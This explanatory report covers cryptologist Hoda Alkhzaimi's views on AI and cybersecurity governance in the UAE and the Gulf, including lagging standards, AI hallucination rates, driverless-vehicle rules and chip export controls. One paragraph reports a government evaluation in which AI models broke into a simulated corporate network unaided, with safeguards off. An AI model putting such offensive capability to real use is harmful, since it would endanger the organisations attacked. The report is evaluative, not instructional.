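# Hoda Alkhzaimi on AI and cybersecurity governance in the UAE and the Gulf

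## Who is Hoda Alkhzaimi, and which institutions govern AI and cybersecurity in the UAE?

Hoda Alkhzaimi is an Emirati cryptologist at New York University Abu Dhabi. Her doctorate, from the Technical University of Denmark, was in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. She also speaks on cybersecurity, AI and technology policy, most often at World Economic Forum meetings. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates, has made AI a national economic project. Federal bodies share responsibility for AI and network security with the governments of individual emirates, above all Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Alkhzaimi has worked alongside several of these bodies, which affects how much weight to give her praise of them.

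### Career and current posts

She grew up in Fujairah, one of the smaller emirates, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's February 2018 profile, *At the Forefront*. Her World Economic Forum biography, *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, lists a first degree from the UAE's national university, a master's in security and cryptology from Grenoble and the Danish doctorate. It also lists master's degrees in international business law and financial data analytics, and an executive MBA.

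In October 2016 NYU Abu Dhabi made Alkhzaimi director of its Center for Cyber Security. She was the first Emirati woman in the post. The university wanted the Center to bring together universities, companies and government agencies in the UAE and the wider Gulf. Its research included digital forensics, the security of electricity grids, trusted hardware and the economics of information security.

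Her career before 2016 is less clear. The university said she had spent ten years in research and development posts and had headed research departments for cybersecurity and cryptology in several unnamed "national initiatives". According to the Forum's biography, she spent the first twelve years of her career in sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). The two accounts seem to cover much the same years. Both could be true, for instance if the research departments were part of companies that the funds owned, but neither account includes a name that would settle the question.

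Alkhzaimi is a former director of the Center, though her biographies also disagree on this point. NYU Tandon's *Hoda Alkhzaimi*, a page at NYU's engineering school in New York, lists her as director. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Hoda Al Khzaimi* gives newer titles in its heading but still lists her as director in the text below, which looks outdated. A 2024 workshop biography, NYU's *Ozgur Sinanoglu*, already gives the directorship to Sinanoglu, a computer engineer who works on hardware security. In January 2025, the organisers of a conference in Doha billed her as "Director Emeritus" in Quantum.Tech's *Hoda Alkhzaimi*, and in November 2025 NYU Abu Dhabi again named Sinanoglu as director. The handover probably came in 2024, though the Forum was still using her old title that October.

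Her main post now is in research translation, the work of turning academic research into products, companies or public services. Emirates 247's *Dr. Hoda Alkhzaimi Appointed to the Academic Advisory Board* (2026) lists her as an assistant professor and associate vice provost for research translation and entrepreneurship as of February 2026. NYU Abu Dhabi's research translation office led the agreement that the university signed in November 2025 with the federal Cyber Security Council, the government's coordinating body for cybersecurity. The two sides promised joint research, contributions to national cybersecurity policy, and practical training for people who want to start cybersecurity companies. The university did not mention Alkhzaimi in its announcement, so her part in the deal is unknown.

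She has three other roles that bear on policy:

- She founded and directs EMARATSEC, a centre for prototyping new technologies, including AI and cryptography. Some of her biographies place it within NYU.
- She has co-chaired the Forum's Global Future Council on cybersecurity, an expert group on that one subject. She held the post in October 2024, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dr Hoda A Al Khzaimi*, an undated biography, puts her time in it at more than six years.
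- In February 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, chose her as one of 26 academics on a new advisory board for emerging technologies. The board gives scientific advice and tracks technological trends. Her statement on joining it was about turning technology into economic value and lasting institutions.

### Investor, adviser and board member

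Alkhzaimi is also a founding partner of Bluverse Ventures, an international venture capital firm, and a co-founder of several start-ups, according to her Quantum.Tech biography. She has advised the boards of Jaguar Land Rover and the Indian conglomerate Tata Group on emerging technologies. The biography also lists joint projects with Google, Meta, TikTok, the airline Emirates and the French industrial company Schneider Electric, among others.

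Some of her positions are closer to the state. Her biography in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists seven board seats, including ones at the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Dubai World Congress for Self-Driving Transport. The biography is undated, so she may no longer hold these seats. Abu Dhabi Polytechnic's *Contact Us* page lists her on an advisory board with a lieutenant colonel from the Interior Ministry's digital security department and the director of the telecoms regulator's cyber emergency team.

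One publication shows how these ties can matter. In October 2024 she was a lead author of the World Economic Forum white paper *Navigating Cyber Resilience in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, which has case studies of Schneider Electric, the UAE and Singapore. The paper's contributors included someone from each organisation or government studied: Schneider Electric's chief information security officer, a consultant from the Dubai Electronic Security Center and the deputy head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The Dubai center then publicised the result as recognition of its work, as Zawya's *World Economic Forum study highlights DESC's innovative efforts* records. The Forum lists all the contributors openly and describes its papers as collaborative, but the UAE case study isn't an outside assessment.

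### Who decides what in the UAE

At the federal level, cybersecurity is mainly the responsibility of the Cyber Security Council, led by Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cybersecurity. The council largely coordinates, building and running a single platform meant to connect the emirates and government entities, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*. The government approved the current National Cybersecurity Strategy in 2025. Feingold (2025), in *'AI is a new oil'*, lists its five pillars as partnership, governance, protection, innovation and technology building. Its stated aims are "safe and swift adoption of innovations", stronger national capabilities, and more partnerships at home and abroad. The pillars are broad enough to cover almost any project, so it is hard to tell from them alone what the government will require of anyone.

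Omar Sultan Al Olama is the UAE's minister of state for artificial intelligence, the first in the world to hold such a post. *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), describes his job as leading the deployment of AI across the country's sectors. He also chairs the Council for AI and Blockchain, which oversees federal AI projects, leaves the execution to subcommittees and reviews their progress each year. The guiding document is the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, which Ray and colleagues date to 2017. It has eight objectives, and its overall aim is to make the UAE a global centre for AI by investing in talent, research, adoption, infrastructure and governance. Its main target is 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of added value from AI.

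The federal rules on how companies and agencies may use AI are softer. In 2024 the government published a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence with twelve priorities, including safety, data privacy, algorithmic bias and human oversight. The charter isn't binding, and Ray and colleagues found no mechanism for enforcing it. Some related law is binding, notably a 2021 federal decree on personal data modelled on the European Union's data protection regulation, but it regulates data rather than AI systems as such.

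The emirates have their own institutions. In early 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. According to Hamamsah (2024), in *Emirati students push boundaries of possibility through AI research*, the council is responsible for developing and carrying out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate. Government and industry leaders sit on the council.

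According to the Forum's white paper, the Dubai Electronic Security Center issues security standards and guidelines for AI, blockchain and connected devices, and runs a platform where public bodies and companies can test their systems. Dubai has also appointed 22 chief AI officers in its police, courts, finance department and elsewhere. Ray and colleagues report more than fifty such officers nationwide, with authority that varies by post.

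A driverless taxi in Dubai, for example, is subject to both emirate and federal rules. An emirate-level law governs how autonomous vehicles operate, and Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority runs the city's programme. The Dubai Electronic Security Center issues the security guidance for the software and connected parts. Federal law covers passengers' personal data. If an attack spread beyond the city, the Cyber Security Council would presumably coordinate the response. According to Ray and colleagues, Dubai's own AI laws would stop applying if the taxi entered a free zone, a district with special rules for foreign investors.

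Saudi Arabia is a unitary kingdom with one National Cybersecurity Authority, so it has no direct equivalent to the UAE's division of labour between a federal council and an emirate's own security centre.

Alkhzaimi views the Emirati approach favourably. "The UAE has much more holistic analysis of technology," she told The National for its article *UAE targets long-term cyber resilience in face of hacking threat* (2024), adding that the country doesn't build a technology for a single use. She contrasted this with what she sees as the usual pattern elsewhere, a race to be first to market that compromises governance and security.

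Is she right? There is some support for her. The ITU put the UAE in the top tier of its 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index, the tier for countries it regards as role models. Öykü Işık, a professor of digital strategy at the Swiss business school IMD, told the same newspaper that the UAE and Singapore had both gone digital early, invested steadily and trained people, and that being small helped. (Işık also contributed to the white paper.)

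The white paper offers less evidence than its tone suggests. Its UAE case study mostly lists bodies, programmes and targets, such as full 5G coverage and a move of all Dubai government transactions to blockchain, both by 2025. It gives no figures on attacks, losses or how fast systems recovered, which readers would want from a paper about resilience.

Ray and colleagues are less positive about governance. They rate the UAE highly overall, at 17.5 points out of 25, and credit it with moving fast. But they found that this speed leaves less room for public deliberation and independent oversight, and they cite a 2026 index of AI and democracy in which the country loses points for lacking laws on algorithmic transparency. Google, which runs AI training programmes with the UAE, supported their study. If that support had any influence, it more likely softened the criticism than sharpened it. "Holistic"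 may be a fair word for how the UAE plans technology, but it is much harder to defend as a description of how the country oversees it.

### The record of her views

Alkhzaimi holds many titles but has left a short public record of opinions. The longest piece is an interview, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Crisis 2030*. She gave it in connection with a conference where she chaired a session on AI and cyber threats, which the Institute of Strategic Risk Management's *Crisis 2030* page dates to 14 November 2019. The Geneva centre published the text on 1 September 2020 and a podcast version later that month. Although the podcast opens with the coronavirus pandemic, another guest in the same episode describes the fires in New South Wales as a current event, which fits late 2019. Alkhzaimi said that security standards lagged behind attacks, but she was speaking three years before ChatGPT,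 and some of the gaps she named may since have closed. She started from the threat model, a list of who might attack a system, how, and through which weaknesses, drawn up before anyone chooses defences.

In a 2023 video, which survives in summary as the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity 2023* (2023), she argued that security by design, which means building protection into a product from the start instead of adding it later, should be compulsory for every new technology. The Forum's 2024 white paper treats security by design as no longer sufficient and calls for cyber resilience, the ability of a system to keep working, or recover quickly, when an attack succeeds. She endorsed the idea in her own words in the press release, the World Economic Forum's *New Report Calls for Global Action to Drive Cyber Resilience* (2024). The paper shows what she was willing to sign, but it is weaker evidence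 of her personal views than the interviews are, since she shared the lead authorship with Gretchen Bueermann of the Forum and twelve other people contributed.

The later sources are a January 2025 Davos panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Cutting through Cyber Complexity* (2025), an article she co-wrote in October 2025, and the ITU statement of February 2026. Nearly all of this material concerns the world at large. Her clearest statement on how the UAE governs technology is a few sentences she gave The National, and anything further about the Gulf has to be inferred from her general arguments.

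Her many conference listings and profiles show who invites her and how she presents herself, increasingly as an economic and investment adviser, but they can't support any claim about what she thinks. The Milken Institute's *Hoda Al Khazimi* page and the Quantum.Tech page are biographies. Her page at the security conference Hack In The Box (HITB) still has placeholders for the title and abstract of her talk. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Prof. Hoda Alkhzaimi* page gives the titles of two sessions, one of them on whether people are ready for the age of AI, but not what she said in either. The Inspiring UAE Women Podcast describes her career.

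## Why does she think rules fall behind attacks and AI products?

Alkhzaimi argued in her 2019 Geneva interview that rules take years to write while an attack takes seconds. At Davos on 22 January 2025, she added that companies gain more by releasing a product early than by making it safe.

### Attacks in seconds, standards in years

In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy interview, she said that attacks can happen "in a matter of seconds", while the standards meant to address them take about three years. She said organisations have plenty of security standards, but "they're not accurate enough on addressing dynamic attacks".

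Three years is a fair estimate. Kev Brear, who was leading work on an international standard for crisis management, said on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy podcast that such standards normally take three to four years. His project had a two-year fast-track timetable, which people had told him was ambitious. The standard came out in 2022, about three years after work began.

Alkhzaimi said an organisation manages risk by drawing up a threat model, turning it into a risk map, working out the impact of each risk, and preparing contingency plans it can afford. She said this process collapses when a mass-market product "did not consider cyber security from the get go". Her examples were driverless cars and blockchains (shared digital ledgers) used to sign contracts.

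She didn't work through either example. For a fleet of driverless taxis, the four steps might go like this:

1. Threat model: criminals could break into the server that sends software updates and use it to send tampered code to the cars.
2. Risk map: one server reaches every car, so this threat ranks high even if a break-in is unlikely.
3. Impact: cars could stop in traffic or ignore obstacles, and passengers' location data could leak.
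4. Contingency plan: the cars reject any update without a valid digital signature, pull over if something goes wrong, and return to the last good version of the software.

If the manufacturer never built in signature checks or a safe mode, engineers can still list the threats and assess how serious they are, but the contingency plan may need new hardware in every car, which few operators could afford. Similarly, a flaw in a blockchain contract system is hard to correct once a city depends on it, because people can't easily alter what a blockchain has recorded.

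### What has changed for driverless cars

"Do we have a risk management standard for autonomous cars? No, we don't," she said. That was roughly right in November 2019, though work on standards had begun. An American engineering guide to vehicle cybersecurity was published in 2016, and the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* shows that a draft UN regulation was under discussion in September 2019. In her own country, the Dubai Electronic Security Center was preparing a security standard for driverless vehicles in July 2018, according to Emirates 24/7's *DESC initiates 'Cyber Security Standard' for AV*.

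Her answer was out of date by the time the Geneva centre published the interview in September 2020. Inside Global Tech reported that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle rules used well beyond Europe, had adopted a cybersecurity regulation on 24 June. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and applied in 54 countries, according to *Three landmark UN vehicle regulations enter into force*, a notice from CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association.

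The current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) follows her four steps closely. An annex lists threats such as insiders who abuse their server access and tampered software updates. Manufacturers must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", consider impacts such as loss of safe operation, build in protection, and be able to detect and respond to attacks. Authorities must refuse approval if a manufacturer skips the assessment.

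The regulation also suggests a way to address her complaint that rules fall behind. Manufacturers must keep their risk assessments current, monitor cars already on the road and report at least once a year, so defences can change without a change to the legal text. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the international standard that replaced the 2016 guide, also sets out a process without prescribing specific technology, but it is voluntary.

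Rules on whether the cars drive safely took much longer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving were adopted in June 2026. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, they had taken roughly ten years, so three years looks optimistic by comparison.

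The UAE's record is mixed. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Dubai passed a law in 2023 and issued the detailed rules under it in November 2025, including a duty to install secure software updates promptly. Ras Al Khaimah, another emirate, passed a law with cybersecurity oversight in January 2026. Abu Dhabi issued its first permits for commercial driverless vehicles in November 2025 and monitors the vehicles in real time. A federal decree of September 2024 left the conditions for inspecting and licensing such vehicles to later Cabinet decisions. Bracewell still listed these as pending in August 2026, so the vehicles were on the road before the federal conditions were set.

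### Commercial incentives and unreliable AI

At Davos the moderator, Katie Drummond of Wired, asked Alkhzaimi how governments can think about resilience when technology moves so fast. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she spoke first about how agile attackers are and then about the economics of AI. Commercial growth drives AI development, she said, and companies want "fast access to market". Academics are trying to remove bias from the algorithms, but their work is slower and doesn't determine how fast AI develops.

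The result, in her words, is "a technology in the hands of the public that is 30% reliable". She accused people of "normalizing the fact of unreliability" by calling hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up, "amazing and poetic and artistic".

(The machine-made summary published with the transcript also credits her with a figure of 66% for organisations concerned about AI's effect on cybersecurity. Drummond gave that figure, citing a World Economic Forum report.)

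There is some evidence of haste among organisations adopting AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *The growing complexity of global cybersecurity* (2025), just over a third of organisations had proper processes for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Her complaint, however, was mainly about the companies developing AI.

The claim about normalisation is weaker, because the public apparently doesn't find hallucinations poetic, though some enthusiasts may. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

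### Is AI "30% reliable"?

Alkhzaimi gave no source for the 30% and didn't say what it measured. Taken literally, it means AI fails seven times out of ten. Most of the recent studies report lower failure rates, though their results vary enormously with the task.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked more than 3,000 answers about the news. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 45% of answers from four popular assistants had at least one significant problem and 20% had major factual errors. By those two measures, the assistants were 55% and 80% reliable. Results were worse in finance, where major models failed on 57% of questions, as Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*.

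*HalluScore* (2026) is the most relevant test for the Gulf because it uses Arabic questions, which were chosen to provoke hallucinations. Claude Sonnet made factual errors in about 36% of its answers. Three other models, including Jais, an Arabic model developed in Abu Dhabi, were wrong more than 80% of the time. That is worse than Alkhzaimi's figure, but everyday questions are presumably easier.

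In programming, a model's ranking can depend on the measure used. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models recommend software packages that don't exist, since an attacker can publish malware under an invented name. Between 3.6% and 5% of the packages mentioned were invented. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package but the lowest rate per answer, because it refused almost a third of the requests.

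Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, argue that accuracy and reliability are different. Among other things, they measure consistency by running the same task several times and scoring it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes. Two AI systems that are both right 30% of the time can get very different scores. One that always succeeds at the same three tasks in ten and always fails at the rest scores a perfect 1, while one with a 30% chance on every task scores 0.16. The first system is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

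The Princeton group found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models. This finding supports Alkhzaimi's general worry much better than the 30% figure does.

### Who is answerable, and what privacy rights are worth

Alkhzaimi called the European Union's risk-based rules "amazing" but said that "the attribution structures are not very clear". Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack or who is responsible for harm done through a system. She seems to worry that someone could launch an attack through an AI platform in another region and face no consequences.

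She presumably had in mind the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. Her view gained some support on liability for harm in February 2025, when the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on who should pay for damage caused by AI. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026), so rules can fall further behind even after they are passed.

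Dubai's law on driverless vehicles is clearer about who is liable. According to Bracewell, the operator must pay for harm regardless of fault and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured passenger doesn't have to identify a hacker. The law also applies in Dubai's free zones.

Finding the attacker is a different problem, and often a technical one. Robert M. Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told the panel that a refinery could explode and nobody would know whether the cause was poor maintenance, a foreign state or a contractor's mistake. If the refinery's operator hadn't collected the data beforehand, it would be gone. Rules can help by requiring records in advance, as the UN vehicle regulation does.

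On privacy, Alkhzaimi argued that a right to be forgotten "doesn't mean anything if the technology is not catching up", since no algorithm can erase a person's traces from the internet. That goes too far, because the EU's right to erasure applies to specific organisations that hold a person's data, and it can require a search engine to drop a link even if other traces remain online. Her argument is stronger for AI models, because developers can't easily remove one person's data from a trained model.

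### Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds

Alkhzaimi cited the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast, as an example of how fast attacks are. "It took seconds," she said. But according to Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, the intruders first logged in on 29 April, eight days before the ransom demand appeared on 7 May. She also called it a supply chain attack, though the intruders got in with a stolen password, not through a supplier.

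Her other example was the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. In the transcript she calls it "the NATO attack", possibly a transcription error. The US government blamed Russian foreign intelligence. SolarWinds says the intruders were in its systems by September 2019, began reaching customers through a tainted update in March 2020, and went unnoticed until that December.

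Alkhzaimi said the SolarWinds attack disrupted 18,000 participants. SolarWinds gave that number as the upper limit on how many customers had installed the infected update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders went on to compromise. Alkhzaimi also put the losses at around 10 billion euros but gave no source.

So "seconds" describes only the last step of an attack, and it is unfair to compare that step with the whole process of writing a standard. The preparation may be getting easier, though. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided. However, safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and the models had some extra starting access.

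Governments can also act fast when they have to. The US ordered federal agencies to disconnect the SolarWinds software on the day the breach became public, and issued security requirements for pipelines within three weeks of the Colonial attack. But both orders came after the damage, which fits her complaint that governments lack urgency until something has gone wrong.

### The panel's replies

Jay Chaudhry, who runs the cloud security company Zscaler, agreed that attackers move faster than large organisations but blamed the organisations' inertia. "Some level of regulation is good," he said. "Over-regulation is always bad." He thought companies already had good reason to protect themselves, because they wouldn't succeed otherwise. His remedy was zero trust, which Zscaler sells and in which the system checks every request for access, even from inside the network.

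Chaudhry and Alkhzaimi disagree about what markets reward. Chaudhry's argument is strongest when the company that neglects security is also harmed by the breach. It is weaker for AI products, because customers suffer much of the harm from a wrong answer.

Lee's reply is harder for her to answer. He said that many infrastructure companies have no idea what is going on inside their own plants, yet want to discuss AI attacks. "Could you just go do the basics?" he asked. The Colonial case supports him, since a second login check would probably have made the stolen password useless, and adding one required no new standard.

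Lee also wanted governments to harmonise their rules, especially for multinationals. This could conflict with Alkhzaimi's call for speed, because companies will face more contradictory rules if every government writes its own quickly and alone. The UAE already has this problem on a small scale, since Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Ras Al Khaimah have separate rules for driverless vehicles.

Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, was the most confident about legislation. His government brought a cybersecurity bill to parliament in March 2024, and it was law by the time he spoke. Operators of critical infrastructure must now meet security standards or face consequences. Malaysia also tightened its data protection law that July. His example suggests a determined government can pass a bill in under a year, though he didn't say how long drafting took.

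Alkhzaimi asked for regulation that is "a bit fast and agile" but didn't describe it. In Geneva she had been slightly more specific, proposing that scientists, technologists, mathematicians and policymakers write standards together. That might improve the standards, but it isn't clear that involving more people would produce them faster.

### Satellites that nobody can patch

In October 2025 she returned to the subject with Bushra AlBlooshi and Heba Ahmad of the Dubai Electronic Security Center. *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* argues that commercial activity in space has grown faster than the rules for protecting it. AlBlooshi had also worked on Dubai's driverless-vehicle standard in 2018.

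Their main example is the 2022 attack on KA-SAT, a communications satellite, which cut off more than 40,000 terminals across Europe and impaired military and emergency communications. The attackers got into the ground network through a badly configured remote-access system and disabled customers' modems without having to touch the satellite, so this case also supports Lee's point about basics. The three authors pair it with a Starlink outage in July 2025, which was a software failure, not an attack, so it supports the case for resilience better than the case for security.

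Old satellites are the clearest example of the problem she described in Geneva. Engineers designed many of them without cybersecurity in mind, and nobody can patch or refit them now. AlBlooshi and colleagues write that more than 1,700 satellites launched before 2000 are still operational. This looks far too high, since the Union of Concerned Scientists counted only about 1,700 working satellites of any age in 2017. The pre-2000 figure may include dead satellites still in orbit.

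They also point out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not mention cybersecurity. It does make states responsible for what their private companies do in space, which partly settles who is answerable.

They recommend security by design, zero trust, checks on suppliers, and systems that can recover from a breach. They want governments to use procurement and national regulation, guided by international benchmarks, and companies to share information about threats. Most of this is sensible for new satellites, but security by design comes decades too late for old ones, whose operators can only protect the ground stations and plan for failure. International benchmarks would also have to go through the slow process that Alkhzaimi complains about, and the authors don't explain how to speed it up.

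### Faster rules in the UAE

The UAE is trying to write laws faster with AI. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, described a "Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem" that the government is developing to modernise lawmaking. She said the UAE had already updated 90% of its federal legislation and that responsibility "must always remain firmly human". Alkhzaimi has not commented publicly on the project, but it fits her wish for policy that moves as fast as technology.

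It may not remove the delays that matter most. The federal rules for driverless vehicles were waiting for decisions by the same Cabinet, and writing a first draft is probably not the slowest part of that process. Ray and colleagues are concerned that the UAE's speed leaves less room for public deliberation, which would also apply here, perhaps more strongly.

Quantum-safe encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, is a more promising case. In *Experts explore frameworks for responsible governance of advanced technologies* (Alzaabi, 2025), Janne Hirvimies, chief technology officer of QuantumGate, says the UAE has announced regulations in this area and that he believes it is the second country to do so, after the US. QuantumGate sells such encryption, so he has an interest in the rules. If he is right, the UAE started regulating before quantum attacks were practical,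 the reverse of the pattern Alkhzaimi describes. Cryptology is her field, but her policy remarks don't cover these rules either.

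## What does she think countries need in order to build their own AI and cybersecurity?

Alkhzaimi wants more countries to develop technology instead of only buying it. In her 2019 Geneva interview she described the kind of research centre she thinks they need to do this, and at Davos in January 2025 she set out what governments, companies and individuals need. People usually call this goal technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run and control the technology it depends on. The idea has official support in the UAE, where an Interior Ministry officer calls it "a cornerstone of national independence" in Trends MENA's *Digital sovereignty Is the new independence, says UAE cybersecurity official*.

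### A research centre for more than engineers

When Alkhzaimi ran the Center for Cyber Security at NYU Abu Dhabi, she wanted security to involve more than computer scientists and engineers. She told the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that the Center had brought in lawyers, social scientists and economists, partly to make security part of the "DNA" of new products. She also said that getting separate fields to work together had produced faster results in several projects, which she didn't name.

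Stolen passwords show how the disciplines might divide the work, though she gave no example herself. Engineers can add a second login check. An economist might ask why a company hasn't bought one, a lawyer might ask who has to pay after a breach, and a social scientist might ask why employees keep switching it off.

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti of the Cyber Security Council takes a similar view. In *UAE can become exporter of cyber security talent, senior official says*, Combs quotes him describing the idea that security is "purely a technical issue" as a persistent misconception. He pointed to weak passwords and other human error.

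The Center's list of research areas is narrower than her description. NYU Abu Dhabi listed seven areas in 2018, and only one, the economics of information security, clearly falls outside engineering, computing and mathematics. Law isn't on the list, though lawyers may have worked on other projects.

It is hard to judge whether the mix of disciplines improved the research. Alkhzaimi said in 2018 that one aim was to help create "an effective industrial cyber security ecosystem", so the obvious measure would be the number of companies founded or products sold. Neither the university's profile nor her interview gives those figures or the number of papers or patents.

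### Women in science and engineering

In 2019 Alkhzaimi was also president of the Emirates Digital Association for Women, a non-profit. By her account, eight women had founded it five or six years earlier. A government ministry pays part of its costs and other Emirati bodies pay the rest. It supports women who do research or start businesses, but she said it also tries to create opportunities for men and children. She later described its purpose to Security Buyer in more economic terms, saying it supports investment and development for "diverse communities".

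She said the founders had noticed global statistics showing too few women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but "that's not the case in UAE". They wanted statistics that represented the Arab world, or at least their own country.

She has since told the newspaper Aletihad that women make up 61% of the UAE's university graduates and more than 36% of its entrepreneurs, and hold two-thirds of government jobs. The graduate figure covers every subject, so it is compatible with her claim but doesn't prove it. The other two are even weaker evidence about science, because neither counts engineers or researchers. If the figures cover only Emirati citizens, they also leave out most of the workforce, since Ray and colleagues put expatriates at 89% of the population.

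Her claim is therefore plausible for students but unproven for people in work. Her own experience suggests that the two groups' situations can differ. When she became president of the association, she said she had faced many career hurdles solely because of her gender, according to The National's *UAE women's rights champion finding a formula for gender equality*.

### Governments, small firms and individuals

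At Davos, Katie Drummond asked how smaller organisations and emerging economies could get fair access to cybersecurity. Alkhzaimi's answer, in the Digital Watch transcript, had three levels:

- **Governments** need room to create their own cybersecurity assets, because each country's infrastructure has home-grown parts that it wants to preserve. She didn't say what counts as an asset. It could be a national encryption system or a laboratory that tests imported equipment.
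- **Companies** need capital and open markets. She complained of "monopolistic approaches" that keep small and medium-sized firms from developing niche ideas.
- **Individuals** need more than lessons in attacking and protecting systems. She wanted them to have "accessible platforms for research and development", where they could experiment freely.

After Malaysia's digital minister raised the question of who counts as a cybersecurity expert, Alkhzaimi said an expert should know the basics of cryptography and AI and also understand law, regulation and geopolitics. Few people have all of this knowledge, so her description fits a research centre like hers better than any one job.

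She ended by warning against developing AI in a few countries and treating all the others as "just deployment structures". A hospital that only installs and uses a foreign diagnostic system may be unable to retrain it for local patients or inspect it for weaknesses, and could lose it if the supplier withdrew. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, quotes an AI developer with the same worry: "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

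### Which chip law did she mean?

Earlier in the panel, Alkhzaimi had blamed "this kind of chip act that was drafted" for slowing hardware development. She said that only certain regions would now be able to join the race.

Her wording suggests she means the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. The act may draw investment away from other regions, but it doesn't stop them from building their own factories.

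The effect she described sounds more like that of export controls. Nine days before the panel, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries, including the UAE, could import. It never took full effect. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and by July 2026 it no longer planned to replace it. But the rule was about buying chips, and she was talking about developing them. She may well have conflated the subsidies with the export controls.

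Her World Economic Forum biography lists an "inclusive global chip and semiconductors infrastructure" among her interests but includes nothing about who would build it. Cost is at least as big an obstacle as any law, because a factory for the most advanced chips can cost $20 billion or more. Few countries could afford that even if the US lifted every restriction.

### Replies from López and Chaudhry

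Oscar López, Spain's digital minister, answered that nobody has full sovereignty over AI, not even the United States. He thought the US, China and the European Union could perhaps do something about it, but he wasn't sure about India.

This doesn't refute Alkhzaimi, who asked for room to build some things, not for self-sufficiency. But it means a country has to choose which parts of its technology it most needs to control.

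López also said Spain's cybersecurity institute was testing hundreds of internet-connected toys, and that half had flaws that could let an intruder into a family's home network. He meant that the problem is too big for any one government. But the tests are also a good example of a security asset a country can build without making chips or AI models.

Jay Chaudhry of Zscaler thought the main shortage was knowledge. He said people should build "a four-foot fence" around the house before they debate a 20-foot one. He also said basic security is cheap, and that a customer spending $1 million on older products could get far better protection from his company for half as much. That is a sales claim, and most small firms could not afford anything close to half a million dollars.

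Chaudhry and Alkhzaimi agree that knowledge matters, but he wants companies to know enough to protect themselves, while she wants people to know enough to invent things. His advice is more urgent for a company that hasn't yet secured its logins, but it won't turn a country into a developer of technology.

### Is the UAE a developer or a deployer?

Alkhzaimi hasn't said publicly which side of her divide the UAE is on. The following assessment applies her argument to the country but isn't her own.

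The UAE does build AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, where she has a board seat according to one of her biographies, has released its Falcon models for anyone to download since 2023. Jais, the Arabic model that did badly in the hallucination test, also comes from Abu Dhabi. But both projects relied on American computing. The institute trained an early Falcon model on Amazon's cloud, and the developers of Jais used a supercomputer in California.

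The research base is growing too. Ray and colleagues report that the UAE ranked fourteenth in 2025 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

For advanced chips, the country depends on the United States. The current terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. Three groups can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

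- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, and its cloud business Core42
- eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Anyone else has to get a licence or apply to join the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or the Commerce Department approves them again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. The condition is odd for an Emirati national champion, since becoming a US company may be the simplest way for G42 to keep its access.

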